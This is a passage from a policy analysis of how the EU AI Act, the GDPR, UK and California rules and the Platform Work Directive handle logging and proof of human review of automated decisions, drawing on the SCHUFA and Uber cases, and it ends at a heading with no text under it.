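Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list covers both the benefit office's system and the bank's credit score. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product, as it does for some medical devices.

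The duties still apply when an organisation has staff review each case. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if people take part in its decisions. Under California's rules, by contrast, genuine human review can exempt a business from the risk assessment.

### How the duties fit together

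| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that reviewers can disregard, override, reverse or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent reviewers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

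For most high-risk systems, Article 12 defines the events to be logged only by their purpose. The system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

Article 14 makes overrides possible but does not require anyone to record them. It also lets the provider choose between building oversight into the software and specifying steps for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of the benefit system could add an "override" button or write in the instructions that an officer must check every refusal before the office sends it.

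If the supplier relies on instructions, the officer may enter the final decision in the office's own payment software. The AI system's log would then show "refuse, 0.81" and the payment software would show a grant. The duties to keep logs cover only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, so they do not require the office to keep the two entries together or make them easy to match.

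The provider also strongly influences what the deployer looks for. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider that never considered overrides could therefore produce a log that omits them and instructions that don't mention them.

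Some of deployers' duties depend less on the supplier. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office can show training with certificates, but authority is harder to document. The Polish managers who forbade overrides would have denied their advisers the authority that Article 26 requires, and the log alone would not have shown this.

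### How long six months is

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. If the supplier runs the benefit system on its own servers, this duty probably falls mainly on the supplier. Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

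Six months is a short time in which to judge reviewers' decisions. In the housing benefit example, the check that confirmed the woman's entitlement came the following year. An office that had deleted its log by then would know that the grant was right but might not know that the system had recommended a refusal. A regulator could reasonably argue that a longer period is "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a benefit system, but the Act does not specify how much longer.

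Under Article 26, a bank counts as meeting the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, and it must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The Act may therefore add less to existing practice at a bank than at a benefit office.

### The minimum list for remote biometric identification

The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. For these systems, Article 12 requires logging that captures at least:

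- when each use started and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

This is the only place where the Act requires a system's log to identify a reviewer. The last item relates to Article 14, which bars the deployer from acting on an identification by the system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

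Suppose a casino's cameras match a visitor with a photograph of a banned gambler. Two employees check the match. One confirms it, the other disagrees, and the casino lets the visitor in. The minimum list would give an auditor the image, the database, the time and both names. It would not show which employee disagreed, so the auditor could not work out how often each employee rejects a match or whether each is usually right.

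The list also does not cover whether the two employees judged independently, which is what makes a second check worthwhile. Suppose each employee would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Of every 1,000 false matches, the casino will act on 40 if the employees judge independently, but on 200 if the second copies the first. The real figure probably lies in between, because the same blurred image can mislead two careful people.

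A second check also causes more true matches to be missed. If each employee wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, one employee alone would miss 50 in every 1,000, while requiring two independent employees to agree would miss about 98. The second check is sensible where acting on a false match does more harm than missing a true one. It would be less clearly so if the database held photographs of missing children.

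The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception may have practical grounds, since a small police station might not have two trained officers on duty at night. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, which is more serious than being wrongly questioned at a casino.

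The Act is also unclear about what the log must contain if a country uses the exception. Article 12 refers to the people who verify results "as referred to in Article 14(5)", the paragraph that contains both the rule and its exception. The exception removes only the need for a second verifier, so the sensible reading is that the log should still identify a single one, though a police force could argue otherwise.

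Article 26 partly compensates when police use a system to identify someone in recorded rather than live footage. Police must document each use in the relevant police file, which the market surveillance and data protection authorities can ask to see, and must report to both authorities every year. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. An investigator can use the file to find out that a search took place, although it might not show how carefully an officer examined the match.

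### Whether the Act already requires a record of overrides

For the benefit system, the bank's credit score and most other high-risk systems, whether the Act requires overrides to be logged depends on which events count as "relevant". On a strong reading, overrides clearly count, because nobody can trace or monitor a system properly without a record of them. On a weaker reading, the provider chooses which events to log and may leave overrides out.

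An example shows why the strong reading is persuasive. Suppose the benefit system recommends 100 refusals a week, of which officers normally overturn ten. A fault in the tax data then causes it to pick the wrong people. It still recommends 100 refusals a week, but officers now overturn 60. A log of the system's outputs alone would show no change, while a log that included overrides would show a sixfold rise in overrides. It is hard to argue that this rise is irrelevant to identifying a risk or to the deployer's monitoring, both of which Article 12 covers.

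Practitioners also give advice that fits the strong reading. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It tells them to have a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is good advice, but it concerns the evidence a deployer should hold, not the events a provider must make the system log.

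Supporters of the weaker reading can point to the list for biometric systems. If the general duty already required logs to identify reviewers, legislators would not have needed to add that requirement for one kind of system. They can also point out that Article 12 asks for traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and a reviewer is not part of the system. On this view, a provider could log only error messages, drops in accuracy and changes in the data.

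The biometric list sets a minimum for systems that legislators considered especially dangerous. It does not show that other systems may omit comparable records. The argument about functioning is stronger, but a reviewer who clicks "override" inside the software changes what the system does next, so the click is arguably an event in the system's functioning. A decision that the reviewer enters in separate payment software is much harder to bring under Article 12.

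The strong reading therefore seems right that a system with a built-in override function should log its use, but it doesn't establish much more. The office can notice the rise from 10 to 60 with only a weekly count of overrides. It doesn't need the officers' names, their reasons or the contents of the screen, or to know whether an officer opened the other 40 files or let the refusals go out unread. A provider could log only anonymous overrides and have a reasonable defence against a regulator who wanted to investigate rubber-stamping.

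The European Commission may clarify this in the guidelines it plans to issue on the requirements for high-risk systems. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Act now requires the planned guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15. Such guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

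### What the draft standards may add

Technical standards could settle the question in practice well before a court does. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Providers can comply in other ways, but many will prefer to follow a standard because it is safer. Three draft standards are relevant, but none yet gives this presumption.

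| Draft | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment since May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft of August 2026; the German comment period ended on 7 October |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international) | Final draft by June 2026 |

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on logging from the European standards body CEN, defines an event to include any change of state or circumstances, and even an expected change that does not occur. An override would qualify, and perhaps also a review that should have happened but didn't. But its examples are changes in sensor readings, performance, security and data, and none of them mentions a person's decision.

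The draft's traceability provisions also support the weaker reading. Logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could do this without recording anything about a reviewer. The provider also decides how much traceability is appropriate. A later clause covers events that help deployers monitor the system, and these could well include overrides. However, the heading "Natural persons involved in review" appears only among the clauses on remote biometric identification.

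The draft sets a stricter rule for how long to keep logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the retention period must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal, this could be much longer than six months.

ISO/IEC 24970 offers better support for recording interventions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the draft as of December 2025, lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, meaning interventions by users or operators. CEN's draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content forms part of its requirements. An intervention trigger in ISO/IEC 24970 could therefore become part of the usual way to comply with Article 12.

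The log contents in VDE's summary mostly suit a technical fault: error codes, severity, retry attempts and recovery steps. The summary also mentions time stamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs, which would help establish who intervened and when. It does not mention the reviewer's reasons, and the standard imposes no fixed format. Logging only interventions would not detect rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who approves everything never intervenes. The system would log those approvals only if the provider treated them as routine operation.

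The international standard is also the closest to being finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, when large changes are unusual. The wording on triggers may still differ from the earlier draft that VDE summarised.

The draft on human oversight has separate clauses headed "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse", according to the contents page in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The draft may therefore distinguish between these acts, which Article 14 does not do. Another clause is headed "Testing for automation bias". This could improve considerably on the Act, which requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of the bias.

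The clause's effect depends on what kind of test it requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. One item on its sample checklist asks whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much. An office could satisfy that item with a ten-minute presentation. In an experiment, testers would show reviewers wrong recommendations and count how many they caught.

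Even an experiment might take place in the wrong setting. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing for the same draft, describes it as primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A supplier that tests its screen on rested volunteers would learn something about the screen but little about officers who have 60 claims to clear by the end of the day.

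As late as February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) described a single planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Logging and oversight now have separate drafts, and the logging draft does not list the oversight draft among the documents it relies on. A supplier might build an override button that satisfies the oversight draft and a log that satisfies the logging draft, without connecting them. The intervention trigger in ISO/IEC 24970 is the most likely safeguard against this, so it is worth checking that it remains in the final text.

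### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged.

Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. The Commission had wanted to link the start date to a decision that the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If CEN publishes its logging standard on schedule, suppliers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt. If it doesn't, they will have to decide for themselves which events are relevant,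 which in practice leaves them free to adopt the weaker reading.

The amendment could also reduce the duties for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that certain requirements of the Act need not apply in full. These can include Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not Article 26. The maker of a medical device might have a lighter logging duty, but a hospital using it would still have to keep whatever logs the device produced.

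Many systems already in use may be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a system first sold or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling or putting into service one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a supplier sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same design to other banks in 2029 without meeting the logging requirements. Private companies have no final deadline, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the benefit office will eventually have to meet the requirements.

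Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers of scoring systems often retrain them on new data, which can change the recommendations and the error rate while the screens and the general method stay the same. If retraining does not count, a bank could use a system whose recommendations differ greatly from those it made in 2027 and still have no duty under the Act to log what its staff do with them.

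## Proving that a person really decided: data protection and employment law

A bank that has no duty to log under the AI Act may still have to prove that its staff make its lending decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies different rules to a decision depending on whether a person was really involved in it. The GDPR does not list events to log, but a bank without records will find it hard to prove that its staff were involved.

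### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a loan or cutting off a driver's income would normally qualify. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

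None of these restrictions applies if a member of staff was genuinely involved, so organisations have a strong reason to say that someone was. European data protection authorities have issued guidelines to stop them from adding a person just for show. As Metikoš (2023) summarises the authorities' test in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities also tell organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

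That assessment describes a process in general, so it cannot show that an officer read a particular woman's file on a particular day. The GDPR's accountability principle partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A benefit office that relies on its officers' involvement to stay outside Article 22 should therefore expect to need evidence of that involvement.

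The GDPR lets organisations choose the form of their evidence that a person really decided, and it sets no period for keeping it. It bars them from keeping personal data longer than they need, and an intervention record contains personal data about the claimant and the officer. An office can justify keeping the record for as long as someone could still challenge the decision, but it has to work out how long that is.

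### SCHUFA and the influence of a score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and said its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had little protection, because the agency would deny making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

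The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but it did not say how much influence is too much. Suppose an agency scores 1,000 applicants for a bank and 300 of them get low scores. The bank refuses 291 (97%) of those 300 and 70 (10%) of the other 700.

These figures suggest that the bank draws strongly on the score. But staff who examined every file could produce the same figures if the score summarised the relevant facts well. To argue that staff did examine the files, the bank would need entries showing what else they considered, ideally including some cases where they formed an opinion before seeing the score.

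If the bank draws strongly on the score, Article 22 applies to the agency, but only the bank has records of what its staff did with the score. The agency would have to get those records from each of its customers to know whether it was making automated decisions.

A bank worried about the 97% could tell its staff to approve a few more applicants with low scores. That would weaken the legal case that the score determines the outcome, without making anyone's review more careful. If staff chose those applicants badly, it would also add harmful overrides.

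### What Uber could not prove in 2023

Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after the company deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber told the court that its software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the two employees also had to agree, and in 2021 the lower court accepted Uber's explanation as showing meaningful human involvement.

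In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human involvement insufficient for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court reasoned that Uber had not shown that its risk team's work in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

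Uber said that the remaining driver had an interview before the deactivation. This was undisputed, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

So the same protocols were enough for the lower court but not for the appeal court. The appeal court's approach seems better, because a protocol describes what employees should do, and the Robodebt scheme shows how far practice can depart from it. But an interview is an imperfect substitute for a record of the review. One employee can interview a driver after already deciding, while another might clear an innocent driver without an interview, by comparing the route with a list of road closures. If the second employee found no closure and confirmed the finding of fraud, only an entry made at the time could show that the check had taken place.

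Overall figures would have helped Uber less than the individual entries. Suppose the software had flagged 1,000 drivers and the risk team had cleared 150. A court could infer that a flag did not automatically end in deactivation, but not that anyone had looked properly at the other 850, who would have included the three drivers.

### How human review can cost a driver an explanation

The appeal court gave three rulings that day, two on Uber and one on Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers had asked about things such as a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how journeys were allocated. The court largely granted the drivers' requests in all three cases. Metikoš explains that the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand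 the reasons for a decision.

However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. The driver who was interviewed did not show that Uber had wrongly refused his request, although software had raised the suspicion against him too. A company that proves human involvement can therefore avoid both the restrictions on automated decisions and the duty to explain the algorithm.

Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The final AI Act, adopted after he wrote, addresses part of this problem. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions based on its output, even if a person was involved.

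Uber and Ola also argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court said this could not justify withholding everything. Uber did not comply with the ruling in time, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

### The fine of August 2026

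A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, helped 171 French drivers complain to CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 it announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises findings about incidents between 2018 and 2022. If Uber's software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. It also temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, and made this permanent if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had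 not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped these practices.

Fairly ordinary events could raise suspicions of fraud. Sterling, who saw the decision for Reuters, gives the examples of a driver who seemed to take an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and one who seemed to accept a trip without intending to complete it. A driver might have had a good reason for either, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked to stop somewhere, and somebody had to look beyond the software's data to find out.

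Uber disputes an important part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

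That figure leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud and covers only one year of the period. But it suggests that Uber could settle much of the dispute over permanent deactivations with a fairly small number of records. Suppose a driver's average rating fell below the limit at 02:14:07 and the account closed at 02:14:09. Nobody could have reviewed the case in two seconds. If instead an employee had opened the file at 10:30, read the complaints and closed the account at 10:52, the record would support Uber's version, although it would not prove that the employee had read them carefully.

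CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations it penalised. This goes further than the 2023 ruling, in which the court accepted that employees might have done something but was not convinced that it mattered. The authority had not published the full decision when it announced the fine, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, and the public summaries do not explain what evidence it used to reject Uber's account. Uber may have had no records of human review, or records that the authority did not believe, and other companies would draw different lessons from each.

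The drivers' side gathered its own evidence. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO helps people obtain the data that platforms hold about them. In *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), it states that research it initiated revealed automated deactivations with no warning or chance to appeal. The association has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing a compensation claim on behalf of drivers. Still, the right of access lets people outside a company test its claims about human review, if the company answers their requests. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the reasons included obstructed access requests and unclear information about how long Uber kept data.

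The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the authority could have fined it up to €1.78 billion and chose a little under half of that. Uber has appealed, and as of October no court had made a final decision. The fine could still be reduced or overturned, since companies have overturned or are challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

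The dates also show how long a company may need to keep its evidence. CNIL received the complaint in 2020, when a deactivation from early 2018 could have been two years old. The fine came six years later. If Uber had deleted its records after six months, the minimum period under the AI Act, it could not have proved that a person reviewed a 2018 deactivation, even if one had.

### What a reviewer must have and what to document

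In March 2025, before it fined Uber, the Dutch authority consulted on draft guidance on human review. According to PPC Land, the draft required assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The version it published that July also expects them to look beyond the algorithm's inputs.

An organisation can document its officers' authority and information quite easily. In the housing benefit example, the office could keep the instruction that allows officers to grant a claim against the system's advice, and a list of the documents the officer opened. Documenting that officers use their authority when they should is harder, since a low override rate can have several causes.

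Review on request does not help people who don't know they can ask for it. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know about this right, according to PPC Land.

Britain has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make most significant decisions this way, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

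A British company therefore risks less than a Dutch one when it claims that a person decided. If the claim fails, the company may have broken its duty to provide these safeguards, but the automated decision will often be lawful. Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, so a company has reason to keep the score or profile that its reviewer saw.

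In recruitment, a log of human intervention has to begin at the first point where software can end an application, because rejecting an applicant is also a decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, software rejects 900, and managers interview the other 100 and hire five. The company can produce detailed notes of 100 interviews and honestly say that people choose its staff. But nobody was involved in the decision to reject the 900, and a log that begins with the shortlist would not show this.

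The UK Information Commissioner issued draft guidance on the new articles in 2026, and employers should check for a final version before they design their records around it. The Commissioner's older guidance on AI warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. It also tells organisations to record each decision an AI system makes, whether the person asked for human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed it as a result.

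This advice does not treat a reviewer who agrees every time as proof of rubber-stamping, but the reviewer has to be able to show some work. Organisations could easily respond by adding a box that reads "I have considered all the evidence", which would prove little, as with "benefit outweighs risk" in a hospital.

### A possible change to Article 22

The EU may make it easier for companies to make decisions without human involvement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under these rules, which were still only a proposal in August 2026.

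The proposal would not have settled the case in Uber's favour, because the company would still have had to show that the decisions were necessary for its contracts with drivers. The finding that it told drivers too little might have stood too. But other companies would have less reason to add a reviewer to each decision just to avoid Article 22. They would still have to offer human intervention afterwards to people who asked for it, so records of those later reviews would matter more.

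### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more clearly than any of the other laws discussed here. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, its technology does not count as replacing human decision-making, and the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The business can also be exempt from a risk assessment on the same basis.

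By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, must give notice, answer questions about how the technology was used, and generally let people opt out. They don't have to offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

A business must keep records of consumers' requests under the privacy law, and of its responses, for at least 24 months. The regulations do not specifically require it to log the human reviews that exempt it from the other rules. A lender could therefore have records of 40 opt-out requests for one product but no records of the 10,000 reviews that it says exempt another product from the rules.

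Since October 2025, the state's employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep applications, personnel records, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. This last category includes both the data that go into a system and the data that result from its use, so a rejected candidate's score should still exist when a dispute begins.

Four years is long enough to cover most of the delays in this section. But the duty applies to records an employer makes or receives, and does not require a manager to write down why they accepted a score. If the manager clicks "reject" without comment, the employer will preserve the score and the click.

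California's SB 947, signed in September 2026 and effective from July 2027, limits how far employers can rely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer accused of breaking it will need to show what its manager did besides accepting the system's output. The four-year retention rule should preserve the output, but evidence of what the manager did will depend largely on what the employer asked managers to record.

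### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone furthest for people who work through apps such as Uber's. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The article has no exception for contracts or consent and covers temporary suspensions, so software alone could no longer block a driver over a suspicious detour.

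This protects drivers' income, but a platform may want to suspend an account within seconds if it really has been stolen or a passenger reports an assault. The platform will now need staff on duty at night to make that decision, and staff who handle hundreds of urgent alerts are likely to approve most suspensions quickly.

The directive partly addresses this pressure. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline those staff for using that authority. Such a rule would have helped an adviser in a Polish job centre whose manager forbade overrides. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how workers are affected by decisions their systems make or support, and share the results with workers' representatives.

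Article 11 produces some records of individual cases. The platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. These documents would have given the Amsterdam court more to examine than Uber's description of its protocols, but a platform could generate both the statement and the reply from a template.

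| Law | What must be kept | For how long | What need not be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period | Any specified details of a review |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Enough to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period | Any specified details of a review |
| California privacy regulations | Consumers' requests and the responses | At least 24 months | The reviews that exempt a business |
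| California employment regulations | Personnel records and automated-decision data | Four years | A manager's reasons for following a score |
| Platform Work Directive | Written reasons, replies to requests for review, and evaluations | No fixed period | How the person reached the decision |

The directive also lets national courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Suppose a driver argues that nobody read her file before the platform suspended her. The court can demand the platform's log, but if the log contains only an employee's name and the word "confirmed", the court will have to decide the case largely on that employee's memory. National legislators can still prevent this by requiring platforms to record when the employee opened the file, what it contained and what the employee checked.

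## What an intervention record should contain

A record that contains only an employee's name and the word "confirmed" is of little use to a court. Most laws on automated decisions let the organisation decide what else to record, so it has to work out what an investigator, a claimant or an auditor will need later.

### One complete entry

The table shows a full entry for the housing benefit case, with invented details.

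| Field | Entry | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and system | Claim HB-20417; income checker, version 3.2; recommends refusal above 0.75 | Whether the current version would make the same mistake |
| Recommendation as shown | "Refuse", score 0.81 | Whether the reviewer changed anything |
| Information on screen | Income on application: £0 a month; income in tax record: £1,900 a month; screen layout 14 | Whether the screen left out the evidence that mattered |
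| Times | Claim opened 12 May 2025, 10:14:05; employer's letter opened 10:16:40; decision 10:21:30; refusal not yet in force | Whether there was time to read the file, and whether the claimant had already lost money |
| Reviewer | Benefit officer, code R-0382, may grant against the recommendation | Whether this person had the authority to disagree |
| Action | Override: refusal changed to grant | Whether the reviewer agreed, disagreed or passed the case on |
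| Reason | Tax record out of date; employer's letter (document 7) confirms the job ended on 28 March | Whether the fault lay in the data, the rule or the model |
| Second reviewer | None required | Whether anyone else checked, and whether they agreed |
| Final decision | Grant, sent 13 May 2025 | Whether a supervisor changed the result |
| Appeal and outcome | No appeal; check on 9 June 2026 confirmed entitlement | Whether the override was right |

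Software can fill in almost all of this, so the reviewer only has to choose an action and type the reason.

The first field has to cover the system's settings as well as its model. If the office had lowered its refusal threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 in April, the same model would have started recommending refusal for claims that score 0.81. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways organisations fall short of the AI Act, and it treats a log with no link to the system's version as a separate failing. It also counts the operator's identity among a log's mandatory fields, which is sensible but goes further than the text of the Act does for most systems.

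The information on screen is probably the easiest field to lose. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, what the clinician had seen. Royce Priem replied that nobody can establish this afterwards, or whether the decision was still reversible, unless the system recorded it at the time. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar view of police databases. If a force suspects an officer of looking up a neighbour, its log should show what information was available to the officer. Screenshots of every case would take up a lot of space and copy a lot of personal data. The record can instead hold the number of the screen layout and the values that filled it, so that someone can rebuild the screen when needed.

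The reviewer's code stays the same from case to case, so an auditor can group her decisions without learning her name. The office keeps the list that links codes to names separately, with restricted access. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026) proposed a similar arrangement. Insurers would have had to record the name, title and unique identifier of the person who denied a claim, but the letter to the claimant would have given only the identifier and contact details. According to the Florida Senate (2026), the bill passed the House by 108 votes to none and then died in a Senate committee.

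The action field needs more options than "agreed" and "overrode". *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open format for recording work that people and AI agents share. The format distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one who never responds. If the benefit system sends out the refusal whenever nobody responds within two days, that refusal is an automated decision, and an empty action field would not show this.

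The outcome field has a similar problem. A blank could mean that nobody checked or that a check found nothing wrong, so "not checked" should be a separate value.

### Every case, or only the overrides

Suppose the office reviews 10,000 claims a year. The system recommends refusing 2,000 and granting 8,000. Officers turn 300 of the refusals into grants and 50 of the grants into refusals. A log of overrides would contain 350 entries and omit the other 9,650 claims, which include every error the officers missed.

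The Florida bill differed in scope, since its list applied to decisions to deny or reduce a claim. If an AI recommended 1,000 denials and staff paid 100 of those claims, the insurer would have had to document the 900 denials but apparently not the 100 corrections. Those corrections are some of the best evidence that staff were doing more than approving the AI's recommendations.

An office should therefore record every reviewed case. The automatic fields cost little more for 10,000 claims than for 350, so the usual objection, cost, applies mainly to what a person has to type, which the office can limit separately.

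### Reasons for agreeing

*Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), an impact assessment by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives a central estimate of 80 seconds for a police officer to type a reason for opening a record. Applying that estimate to the benefit office produces the following totals.

| Which claims need a typed reason | Number of reasons | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
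| Overrides | 350 | 8 hours |
| Overrides and all refusals | 2,050 | 46 hours |
| Every claim | 10,000 | 222 hours |

The first option is the cheapest, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. An officer who is behind schedule can save 80 seconds by accepting a refusal she doubts. Over a year, this could discourage the overrides the office most wants.

The second option removes that incentive for refusals, because accepting a recommended refusal takes as much typing as reversing it. Officers would have to do much of this writing anyway, since a refused claimant usually needs to know why. The option still leaves officers with a small incentive to accept recommended grants. For most benefits that seems tolerable, because the office can often get an overpayment back more easily than a family can recover from losing its rent money. A fraud team might reasonably disagree, and could ask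 for reasons on a random sample of accepted grants.

The wording of the question also matters, because hospital staff who were required to give reasons soon entered filler. Someone who hasn't opened the file will find it harder to answer "Which document decided this claim, and what does it show?" than to fill in "Reason for decision".

### The reviewer's opinion before the recommendation

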